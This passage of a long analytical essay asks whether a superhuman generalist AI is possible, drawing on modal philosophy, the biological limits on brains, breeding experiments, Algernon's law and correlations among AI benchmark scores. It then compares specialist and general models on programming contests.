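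The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for perpetual motion in 1775, some seventy years before physicists formulated the law of conservation of energy. This was reasonable, because when hundreds of different designs all fail, the best explanation is an obstacle they share. Nobody has built a superhuman generalist either, but successive AI systems have become more capable and more general, whereas every proposed perpetual motion machine failed. The history of perpetual motion is therefore a poor reason to think that a superhuman generalist is impossible, though it is a good reason to distrust the inference from "no known constraint" to "possible", since the constraint existed before anyone knew of it.

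### What Deutsch's principle assumes

Deutsch argues that anything the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable given the right knowledge. An obstacle that nobody could overcome, whatever they knew, would in his view itself be a law of nature, so no possible task could face one. But he allows that nobody may ever perform a possible task well, either by accident or because of a "parochial" obstacle, such as a lack of knowledge or wealth. His principle may therefore only seem to repair the inference.

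The argument assumes that every permanent obstacle is a law or follows from one. This is plausible, but it makes the principle close to a definition of "possible". The obstacle may be an undiscovered law, or a remote consequence of well-known laws, as Bode's integral is a consequence of how feedback works. Accepting the principle therefore does not change the chance of an undiscovered constraint, and someone who accepts it still needs to estimate *d*.

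Deutsch doesn't count a lack of wealth as a constraint, so a machine that needed all the metal in the Earth's crust could still be possible in his sense. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* points out that he also claims only that people *can* solve their problems, not that they will.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch uses the example of a simple fusion reactor. Engineers cannot yet build one, but physicists are confident, with good reason, that no law forbids it. They have a well-tested theory of atomic nuclei, and stars already run on fusion. Nobody has a comparable theory of how abilities combine, or an example of a mind that has them all.

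In the essay on the Oxford Martin School site, Deutsch argues that AGI must be possible because computation is universal, which implies that a computer could emulate a brain. He doesn't rely on the absence of known obstacles either, which would be a much weaker reason. An emulated brain might run faster than the original, but it would have the same mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Emulation alone gives no reason to think that one mind could be both the best mathematician and the best diplomat.

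### Existence proofs and imagination

The simplest way to prove that something is possible is to produce an example, and van Inwagen accepts this kind of proof. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) explains that he also thinks we know many everyday possibilities without an example, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left. But he denies that we can know about possibilities remote from ordinary life, even if we can imagine them.

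One of van Inwagen's examples is a thick, transparent sheet of solid iron. We can easily picture a scientist holding up a clear sheet to a cheering crowd and thanking everyone who helped him make transparent iron, but the scene would look the same if he were a fraud with a piece of glass. *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, by Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri, quotes a passage in which van Inwagen says that to imagine the iron itself, we would have to think in the kind of detail that physicists use to explain superconductivity.

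We can just as easily picture a machine that proves a famous conjecture and brokers a peace treaty on the same day. But we picture these results without picturing how the machine produces them, so we would imagine the same thing if two machines were doing the work, or if the machine used more electricity than the world produces.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Chalmers's distinction between negative and positive conceivability. A scenario is *negatively conceivable* if we cannot rule it out by reasoning alone, and *positively conceivable* if we can coherently imagine it in enough detail to see that the claim in question would be true. People who don't know that water contains hydrogen cannot rule out water without it, but only because they are ignorant of chemistry. Premise 2 of the numbered argument is similar, since it reports a failure to rule something out.

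Van Inwagen's scepticism is about *metaphysical* possibility, which philosophers usually take to be broader than physical possibility. This makes little difference to the argument. On that view, whatever is physically possible is also metaphysically possible, so if we can't establish that something is metaphysically possible by imagining it, we can't establish that it is physically possible that way either.

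Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object that his scepticism depends on a theory in which we learn what is possible by imagining whole possible worlds, and they doubt that it is obvious that such worlds exist. But they defend a weaker claim that they think supports the same advice about method. *Modal epistemology made concrete* defends conceivability as evidence of possibility, partly because doubts about it threaten a well-established philosophical practice.

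Other ways of supporting a claim about what is possible don't rely on imagination. On Sonia Roca-Royes's account, described in the encyclopedia, she knows that her office table can break because a similar table broke. Reasoning from similar cases gives some support to the possibility of a superhuman generalist. If one brain can master physics and a similar brain can master diplomacy, the first could probably have mastered diplomacy instead. But the comparison does not show that it could have mastered both to the same standard. On Bob Fischer's account, also in the encyclopedia, we are justified in believing an extraordinary possibility only if it follows from a theory we are justified in believing. For combined abilities, this would have to be a theory of the trade-offs in combining them, which we don't have.

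### Whether the limit could be us

Kelly expects intelligence to have a limit because other physical quantities, such as temperature and speed, are finite. On The Technium he asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" He suggests that humans may be at the maximum or only a short distance below it.

But a limit can exist and be very far away. The speed of light, for example, is about 25 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter. Kelly also partly answers his own question when he writes that calculators and search engines already exceed people in some dimensions, since people are clearly not the limit there. His question is still fair for abilities in which machines have not overtaken people, and for all abilities combined.

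For any single ability, not knowing where the limit lies gives us no reason to place it at the human level. Skilled people show that the limit can't be below the best human performance, but it could be at that level or anywhere above it, so anyone who places it exactly there needs a reason. Even limits slightly above the human level would allow a superhuman generalist, although a less impressive one.

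Kelly's doubt is harder to answer for a combination of abilities than for a single one. If the human record on each test in the earlier table is 60, neither of the best designs beats people on both. If different people hold the two records, this can happen without the Pareto front passing suspiciously close to any actual person. The argument that a limit at the human level would be a strange coincidence therefore works well for one ability at a time, but poorly for all of them at once.

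Finding no constraint doesn't settle whether the abilities can combine. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* describes a similar stalemate, in which one philosopher starts from the possibility that he exists without anything material and concludes that he is immaterial. An opponent starts from the possibility that he exists without anything immaterial and concludes the reverse. Neither has better grounds for his starting point. Similarly, nobody knows of a law that either prevents the abilities from combining or guarantees that they can.

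### Who has to prove what

Anyone who claims that something is possible or impossible needs to give a reason, but someone who says "I don't know" does not.

A defender of the superhuman generalist has good evidence about many individual abilities but still needs evidence that one system can combine them. A system that was superhuman at several very different skills, and did not get worse at any of them when engineers added another, would provide much of that evidence. A sceptic who says that no such machine is possible has to name a constraint and show that it limits every design to the level of the best humans or lower. Hoel, Kelly, and Landgrebe and Smith have not done this. Until the defender provides the missing evidence or a sceptic establishes such a constraint, we can only estimate the probability that a superhuman generalist is possible.

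The probability needed to justify a decision depends on the decision. An investor asked to fund a superhuman generalist can reasonably demand evidence that engineers know how to build one. Someone planning for disasters needs much less evidence, just as an inspector who thought a bridge had a 40% chance of collapsing would close it without waiting for proof.

It is far easier to show that there is a best possible agent for given resources. The counting argument from the first section is enough to show this for a stated set of tasks and a digital computer with finite storage, though it doesn't cover machines made from every possible arrangement of matter. Showing that a *particular* system is the best is much harder, because it requires proving that no other design does better. Not having found a better design is weak evidence that none exists, for the same reason that not having found a constraint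 is weak evidence that there is none.

Anyone who argues that a perfect agent is possible bears the entire burden of proof and cannot meet it, because it has been proved that no learner succeeds at every conceivable task. Deutsch's principle does not help, since even for possible tasks it guarantees only accuracy short of perfection.

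## Whether the limits on evolved brains bind machines

A sceptic who has to name a constraint on intelligence can point to the obstacles to improving the human brain, which biologists know a good deal about. If the same obstacles keep every machine at or below the human level, premise 2 is false.

### Why bigger brains bring diminishing returns

A brain needs a lot of energy, especially early in life. A newborn's brain uses 65% of the body's energy at rest, more than three times an adult's share, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011). Bigger heads also make birth harder, because walking upright limits the width of the birth canal. Babies could be born with smaller brains that went on growing for longer, but as Bostrom and colleagues point out, growing up more slowly was much riskier for our ancestors than it is today.

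Even without these problems, a bigger brain would have trouble keeping its parts connected. *Neurons*, the cells that process signals, communicate along fibres called *axons*. A cow has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse. For each cow neuron to connect to the same fraction of the others as a mouse neuron does, it would need 100 times as many connections, and the whole brain would need 10,000 times as many. No brain has room for that, so larger brains divide into specialised areas, with many connections inside each area and few between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that this division makes up for the shortage of connections and doesn't show that an animal is smarter.

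Distance is a problem too. Doubling the width of an axon doubles the energy it uses but speeds up its signals by only about 40%, so an axon has to be about four times as wide to carry signals twice as fast. If a brain doubled in length, breadth and height with no increase in delays, each axon would be twice as long and four times as wide. It would then have 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 times its old volume, while the whole brain would have only eight times its old volume. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* estimates that axons and their fatty sheaths already fill about half the human brain. In the enlarged brain, they would need about twice the brain's total volume.

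Real brains compromise between signal speed and space. Larger species have thicker axons, which take up a growing share of the brain but still aren't thick enough to prevent longer delays. A signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Brains can't just do without their long connections, either. Scientific American describes two studies from 2009. One found that people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs, and the other, on 29 people, found that those with the most direct communication had the best working memory.

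Smaller neurons pack more closely together but make more errors. A neuron produces its electrical signals with *ion channels*, valves that random heat can knock open or shut. Stiffer valves would make fewer errors but take more energy to operate. Neurons instead use many loose valves, so that the errors average out. If 100 channels are each open half the time, the number open typically strays from 50 by about 5, or 10%. With 10,000 channels, the typical error is 1%. A thin axon has few channels, so a single one that opens by accident can set off a false signal.

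*Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) used computer models of rodent and squid axons to study the effects of noise. The noise added signals, deleted some, shifted their timing and split them into groups, although fewer than 1% of signals failed outright. Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a diameter of 150 to 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* reports a lower limit of 80 to 100 nanometres, calculated by Faisal and others. Both estimates set a minimum size for useful axons, and Laughlin thinks the thinnest ones in the cortex are already close to it. They probably fire about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would fire more than 100.

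Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit like the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns, with each addition to the brain worth less than the last. The size at which further growth stops being worthwhile also depends on the brain's design. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as the brain does, but the neuroscientist Jon Kaas found that in primates they stay nearly the same size. As a result, humans fit about 100 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms of brain, while a rodent with that many would need a brain of 45 kilograms, about 32 times as heavy.

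The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth thinks there may be few such improvements left. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, but he finds the same basic circuits in all of them for vision, smell, navigation and remembering sequences of events. When separate lineages arrive at the same solution, it is often close to the best available, so these shared circuits are reasonable evidence that neurons can't do those jobs much better. But the animals' circuits had to be made of neurons, aKind of constraint that machines don't have.

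### Breeding animals that learn better

Experimenters can breed animals for intelligence and measure what the animals lose in exchange. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, describe and defend such an experiment on guppies, small tropical fish. The researchers started with three groups of 75 breeding pairs. They had to kill a guppy to weigh its brain, so they let each pair breed first (*Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*). They then weighed the parents' brains and bred from the offspring of parents whose brains were unusually large or small for their body length. Each group produced one large-brained line and one small-brained line.

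After two generations, the lines differed by 9% in relative brain size, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. The researchers then trained females with cards that showed two or four symbols, putting food beside only one of the cards. When they took the food away and watched which card each fish swam to first, the large-brained females did better. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

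*Being Smart Comes at a Price* reports that the large-brained fish had smaller guts, by 8% in females and 20% in males. They also had fewer offspring, even though the researchers gave them plenty of food.

The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the test measured learning. They suggested, for example, that the small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had less chance to connect the symbols with food. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that every fish ate the training food every day, because it got no other food. They also tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant difference in preference for one number of symbols.

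This answers the objection, but a larger brain may not improve every kind of learning. Selection continued, and by the fifth generation the lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, and found that brain size didn't predict how they learned it. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the theory that large brains evolved at the expense of guts, said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the result beyond guppies.

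In fruit flies, better learning comes with different drawbacks. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, bred several populations of flies for better learning and found that their ability to compete fell. *The quick are the dead*, a review of such experiments, adds that flies bred for learning compete worse as larvae and live shorter lives. The trade-off also seems to work in reverse. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that long-lived flies learned almost 40% less well when young, although the difference disappeared with age.

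The drawbacks of better learning can also be small. *What are the costs of learning?* compared parasitic wasps bred for fast learning with ordinary ones and found no difference in lifespan, fat reserves or number of offspring. When the experimenters stopped selecting for learning, the ability gradually returned to its old level, which suggests that it has some hidden drawback, but not a large one. Large-brained guppies even survived better when housed with predators.

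Breeders improved learning in all three animals, so none had reached the highest level its biology allowed. In guppies and flies, at least, the drawbacks that may have held learning back were smaller guts, fewer offspring, weaker larvae and shorter lives, and a machine has no guts or larvae. None of these experiments shows that better learning makes an animal worse at another mental skill, a trade-off that could prevent one machine from having every ability.

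### Algernon's law

Algernon's law predicts drawbacks like these. The name comes from the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery temporarily makes a mouse and then a man more intelligent. *What is Algernon's Law?* quotes Yudkowsky's original version, "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". The reasoning is that if a single mutation could have made our ancestors much more intelligent without any drawback, its carriers would have had more children and by now everyone would have it.

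The law is limited to "simple" and "major" improvements because a complex one might need many mutations at once, and a minor one might spread too slowly to have reached everyone. It also concerns only the number of descendants a person leaves, so a change that doubled someone's intelligence but halved her fertility would be consistent with it.

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) gave an early version of the three reasons described earlier for why evolution may have missed an improvement. Each reason is also a way around Algernon's law. Bostrom and Sandberg were considering changes to people, but each reason has a counterpart for machines.

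Conditions have changed since the human brain evolved. Surgeons, for example, can now deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal. Conditions for a machine differ far more. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, while a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses five million times as much, though it may do less thinking per watt. A machine doesn't have to survive childhood or find its own food, and if an improvement doubles its running costs, its owners only have to decide whether it's worth the money.

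Changed conditions can also make a mental trade-off less important. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that our ancestors needed to notice movement at the edge of their vision more than they needed to concentrate on a page of text for hours. Drugs such as methylphenidate and amphetamine can shift the balance towards concentration and away from more relaxed and wandering thought. A person has to choose between these states, but a machine's owner could run one copy that concentrates and another that keeps watch. This would replace the trade-off with the expense of running both copies, although someone would still have to make them work together.

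Another way to escape Algernon's law is to want something other than descendants, such as mathematical talent. But Bostrom and Sandberg warn that anyone who relies on this exception should be able to explain why the improvement would have left our ancestors with fewer children. Otherwise, that person may have overlooked a serious side effect.

Machines escape these limits more completely, because their builders can select directly for skill at proving theorems or negotiating treaties. But the room for improvement above the human level depends on the ability. Natural selection put little pressure on the ability to prove theorems, so human mathematicians could easily be far below what is possible. Persuading and reading other people probably helped our ancestors survive and have children, so there may be less easy improvement left in diplomacy than in mathematics. Bostrom and colleagues make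 a similar point about musicality and artistic creativity, which probably helped to attract mates.

The last way is to use designs natural selection could never have reached. Living cells build things out of proteins in water, with weak chemical forces. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond takes about 20 times the energy that powers most enzymes, so no animal has diamond teeth, and none could have grown a silicon chip. Bostrom and Sandberg add that a missing material is not enough of an explanation if natural selection could have achieved the same effect by other means. They also urge caution, because living things often do with primitive materials what engineers can't do with the best modern ones.

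Natural selection also changes organisms in small steps, none of which can make them less fit. Bostrom and colleagues use the appendix as an example. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix gets inflamed more often, so selection works against the intermediate steps and the organ stays. Biologists call such a trap a *local optimum*. An engineer can build worse intermediate versions on the way to a better design, provided she has the money and doesn't need to sell them.

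Some good designs are unstable under sexual reproduction. A person with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resists malaria, but a person with two copies has a dangerous anaemia. Ideally, everyone in a malarial region would have exactly one copy, but that can't last because each child of two such parents has a 25% chance of inheriting two. Engineers don't have this problem because they can copy a good program exactly.

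Even a useful mutation usually disappears by chance, a process called *genetic drift*. By a standard approximation, about 0.2% of new mutations that improve fitness by 0.1% spread through a large population. The rest die out, usually because their first few carriers happen not to pass them on. A mutation that survives takes about 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of the population to half of it, according to Bostrom and colleagues. That is 230,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years, whereas a software company can send an improvement to all its machines overnight.

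These arguments are more useful for changing people than for building machines. As Bostrom and Sandberg say, it is much easier to put new wheels on a car than to design a car from scratch. Someone who improves a human brain starts with one that already works, whereas someone building a superhuman generalist has to create the whole mind. The arguments show that the builder can ignore many of the obstacles that natural selection faced, but they don't provide a method for building that mind.

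### Miles's ceiling

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), James Miles argues that natural selection can never produce anything more intelligent than humans, on any planet. He believes there are two limits on intelligence.

The lower ceiling comes from the need to keep groups stable. Clever animals are better at cheating one another, and too much cheating breaks a group up. Wildebeest move in herds of tens of thousands, but baboon groups usually number no more than a couple of hundred, and chimpanzee groups rarely more than a hundred. Advanced thought needs far larger groups, in which people can specialise and each generation can learn from the last. So other animals stay below this ceiling. Humans passed it in a transition that Miles associates with language and considers a one-in-a-billion event.

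Miles argues that humans are already at the upper limit of evolved intelligence because, once culture holds groups together, natural selection has nothing left to act on and stops making people more intelligent. If so, any other civilisation in the universe should have stopped at about the same point, with an average IQ around 100.

The upper ceiling is the weaker of the two, because culture doesn't stop natural selection. After people took up dairy farming, selection began to favour adults who could digest milk, which Bostrom and colleagues date to the last 5,000 to 10,000 years. They also cite reports from 2005 that selection has recently favoured new variants of genes involved in brain development. Even if those reports are wrong, selection acts on intelligence whenever inherited differences in it affect how many children people have. *What is Algernon’s Law?* claims that people with higher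 IQs have fewer children. If so, Miles could be right that we are not evolving to be more intelligent, but the reason would be that selection favours lower intelligence.

The lower ceiling is more plausible, since cheating is a problem for social animals. But group size also depends on other things. Miles himself notes that wildebeest don't need to cooperate to eat grass. He also infers what must happen throughout the universe from a single species that got past the ceiling.

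Miles limits his claim to natural intelligence. If selection stopped improving our minds as soon as culture began, our level of intelligence depends on when that happened and is no evidence of how intelligent a mind can be. Someone who thinks a superhuman generalist is possible could therefore accept the whole argument, which fits well with Bostrom's view that we are close to the least intelligent species able to start a civilisation.

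Something like the lower ceiling could still apply to a machine made up of many agents if they had conflicting aims and could cheat one another. Miles worries that AI developers who imitate natural selection will get minds that compete without compassion. But developers can also give every copy the same aim, which natural selection could not do for a troop of baboons.

### Which limits carry over

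The limits on brains come from the materials of the body, the way natural selection works, and the nature of information processing. Only the limits from information processing apply to every possible machine, but several of the others have counterparts that do, as the table shows.

| Limit on brains | Source | What a machine still faces |
|---|---|---|
| Head size at birth | Body | Nothing |
| Energy from food | Body | Computing uses energy and gives off heat |
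| Slow axons | Body | No signal travels faster than light |
| Unreliable ion channels | Body | Very small parts of any kind make errors |
| Local optima, drift and slow spread | Natural selection | Limits of its own training |
| Cheating in groups | Natural selection | Possible conflict between agents |
| Crowded connections | Information processing | The same problem, with different materials |

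Errors in small parts are a good example. Scientific American notes that the compromise between energy, noise and information also affects optical fibres, radios and computer chips. Chip designers can't avoid it, but they aren't bound by the figures that apply to protein valves in a warm, wet cell. The 150-nanometre limit on the width of an axon doesn't determine how small a transistor can be.

Natural selection's limits don't apply to machines, but training has similar ones. Engineers train a neural network by making many small adjustments, most of which reduce its errors, so training, like evolution, can settle on a design that is good but not the best. Engineers can move on from such a design more easily than evolution can, because they can start again with a larger network or a different arrangement and copy any success exactly. But they may still not know which of countless other designs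 to try.

Crowded connections matter most to whether one machine can have every ability. A brain with more specialised areas needs more communication between them, and so does a machine with more specialised parts. If each part needs a direct link to every other, 10 parts need 45 links and 1,000 parts need 499,500. Engineers can avoid most of these direct links by letting parts share links, as telephones do, but then messages may have to wait until a link is free.

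Signal delays can limit machines more than brains, relative to the speed of their components. The fastest axons carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so a signal takes a little over a thousandth of a second to cross a human brain. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the signal arrives before the neuron could fire again. In a data centre 200 metres across, a signal in a cable takes about a millionth of a second to cross. That is over 1,000 times faster, but a processor running at two billion cycles a second goes through 2,000 cycles in that time. A large machine therefore has to do most of its work locally to benefit from its speed, because its distant parts can't exchange data at every step.

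This makes it harder to combine abilities when a problem needs all of them at once, but it doesn't limit the machine to human speed. Even if the machine waited for a message from the far side of the building before every step, signal speed alone would allow a million steps a second, 5,000 times as fast as a neuron can fire.

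## Whether skill at one task costs skill at another

The breeding experiments showed that better learning can leave an animal with fewer offspring or a shorter life, but they didn't show that it weakens another mental skill. Test scores are more direct evidence on that question. If skills compete for a fixed supply of resources, then among systems with equal resources, those that are better at one task should tend to be worse at another. If skills don't compete, scores on the two tasks should be unrelated or rise together.

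Hoel expects skills at different tasks to compete. On The Intrinsic Perspective, he also predicts that specialists would outcompete any intelligence that did fairly well across a very broad range of problems.

### Scores that rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904. Psychologists often summarise the pattern with the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. It typically accounts for 40–60% of that variation, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share is

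[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k*.

With ten tests, a share of 40–60% therefore corresponds to correlations of about 0.33 to 0.56. Ten unrelated tests would give a share of 10%.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Spearman suggested a general mental energy. Others think that different tests draw on overlapping mental processes, or that learning one skill helps people develop others, as when a child who reads well also learns more history. If the last explanation is right, this effect is the opposite of a trade-off.

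Researchers have run the same kind of analysis on AI models instead of people. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 96 configurations of leading models (one model at two effort settings counts as two) on 12 benchmarks, from academic questions to simulated professional work. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers 83 models in six creative domains, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) analyses another set of scores.

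Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into a single capabilities index, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on the same numerical scale. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how much of the index's data one dimension can capture.

| Study | Tests | Variation captured by one component or factor |
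|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Zhu | 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks | Almost 70% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the share depends on which tests the researchers chose and how many. But most are higher than the human range. If one model is better than another at mathematics, it is usually better at writing programs too.

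### How a larger budget can hide a trade-off

But none of these figures comes from a comparison of systems with equal resources. Among people, illness, poor nutrition or a lack of schooling can lower all of a person's scores at once, which can hide a trade-off within each brain. AI models differ far more in resources than people do. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, so a leading model may have been trained with 16 times as much as one released two years earlier.

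Differences in training budget can hide a trade-off between skills. Suppose builders divide a model's training budget between proof and negotiation, and each unit spent on a skill adds one point to the model's score on that skill. With a fixed budget, raising one score by a point lowers the other by a point. But a model with a budget of 28 units, split into 15 for proof and 13 for negotiation, outscores a model with a budget of 8, split into 5 and 3, on both tests.

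If *T* and *D* vary independently from model to model, the correlation between the two scores is

(Var *T* − Var *D*)/(Var *T* + Var *D*),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If *T* varies three times as widely as *D*, the correlation is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. That is almost exactly the average Zhu found, although in this example every gain has an equal cost.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of size from models' scores on 19 reasoning tasks. He predicted each model's scores from its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside its network, and then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and some pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

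Zhu made a similar adjustment for release date, because the makers of most leading models no longer publish parameter counts. After the adjustment, the main factor accounted for 59.6% of the variation the tests share, down from 74.5%. But the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5.

The correlations that remain after these adjustments don't show that trade-offs are absent, because size and date measure resources only roughly. The number of parameters explained about 47% of the variation in Kearns's main factor, and release date about 50% in Zhu's. In the example above, removing half the variance in *T* lowers the correlation only to (4.5 − 1)/(4.5 + 1), or about 0.64, even though the trade-off is total. Adjusting can also remove too much, because newer models benefit from better training methods as well as bigger budgets. Zhu points out that part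 of what the adjustment removes is real progress.

Comparing models of the same period avoids some of this. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 in its collection of benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Krakauer therefore analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks. The first component captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. We would expect this fall if developers had started to choose between skills. However, the later group contains only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. Scores near the top of a benchmark also leave little variation to correlate.

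Even a severe hidden trade-off wouldn't rule out a superhuman generalist. If the best people score 10 on each test in the example, no model with *T* = 4 can beat them on both, but the model with *T* = 14 does. The trade-off means that a generalist needs more resources, and it limits how capable an agent can be with a given amount of them.

### What a single score leaves out

After removing the main component from its data, Epoch AI found a second one that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on it are good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. This fits Anthropic's known interest in programming and suggests that improving one skill doesn't automatically bring the others up to the same level.

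Krakauer's second component captured about 7% of the variation. It separated simple programming and school arithmetic from harder mathematics and science. In a wider set of tests, a programming benchmark and a difficult general-knowledge test had a correlation of 0.04, although few models had scores on both.

Researchers disagree about how many abilities the scores reflect. Zhu found that the 12 benchmarks measure one ability, using a rule fixed in advance, while Kearns's data supported five. Zhu also tested whether extra factors help predict a model's score on a benchmark excluded from the analysis. For four benchmarks of professional and practical work, the average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, so there is some evidence for several abilities, but it is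 weak.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and they improve together only because customers want them all and developers pay for that work. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

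The distinction affects the cost of a superhuman generalist more than its possibility. In a contingent world, someone has to pay for every skill, including obscure ones that few customers want. But skills can require separate training without weakening one another, just as a pianist who takes up Portuguese has to study it from the beginning but doesn't play any worse.

### Generalists against specialists

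OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialist with a more general successor. OpenAI made the specialist, o1-ioi, by giving extra programming training to o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers. It entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, with a strategy that people had designed. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. The programs were grouped by their outputs on test inputs, the groups were ranked, and programs from the best groups were submitted. Within the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, about average for the contestants.

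OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer model, without the hand-built strategy. For each problem, o3 wrote about 1,000 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It had learned its own strategies in training, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a fast one.

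Specialising helped a great deal within one generation of models. On Codeforces, a site that ranks competitive programmers, o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra programming training raised it to 1807, and the full hand-built strategy raised it to 2214. The next general model, o3, had a rating of 2724, but it also had more training than o1, so the comparison is uneven.

A rough calculation shows why this could happen often. Suppose that a model gains 10 points at a skill for each tenfold increase in the computing power spent on it, and that training on one skill does nothing for the others. A generalist that divides its budget equally among ten skills will then score 10 points less on each than a specialist with the same total budget, but it can catch up by using ten times as much. If budgets keep growing fourfold a year, this takes about 20 months. Even a generalist with a thousand unrelated skills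 would need only about five years. Newer specialists will still be ahead, since their budgets grow too, but human performance doesn't improve nearly that fast.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialist system from NVIDIA that attempted the 2026 IOI problems under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial, and nobody from the competition supervised it.

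Before the contest, Ficek and colleagues had given two general models extra training in programming and compared them with models from other developers. The table shows the percentage of points or problems each model got with a single attempt on two 2025 contests and the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark.

| Model | IOI | ICPC | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, before | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
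| Small model, after | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Large model, before | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Large model, after | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.8 | 69.6 | 78.2 |

With the extra training, the small model roughly matched a model 18 times its size without that training. This is a strong argument for specialising on a limited budget. But two general-purpose models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2, beat both of NVIDIA's specialists on all three tests. Their makers may have spent much more on them, so this comparison doesn't hold resources equal either. GLM 5.2 was best on two tests and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the third, even though all three measure programming.

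The specialists began as general models and learned from solutions written by another general model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Hand-built strategies can help general models too. The general model gpt-oss-120b reached the gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI with a method for choosing among its many attempts (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*).

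Chess programs and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, are the usual examples of specialists that clearly outperform general systems. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute AlphaFold's success to training and design choices made for that one task. They accept that engineers will need to know less about proteins to build such a system as computing power grows, but think the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. OpenAI's results fit this distinction between expert knowledge and specialization. The expert-designed strategy became unnecessary, but the comparison between o1-ioi and o3 gives no evidence that concentrating on programming had stopped being useful.

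### Interference and forgetting

Extra training in programming shows a trade-off only if it makes the model worse at something else. This can happen when two tasks require opposite changes to the same parameter during training. Goldfeder and colleagues call this harm between tasks *negative transfer*.

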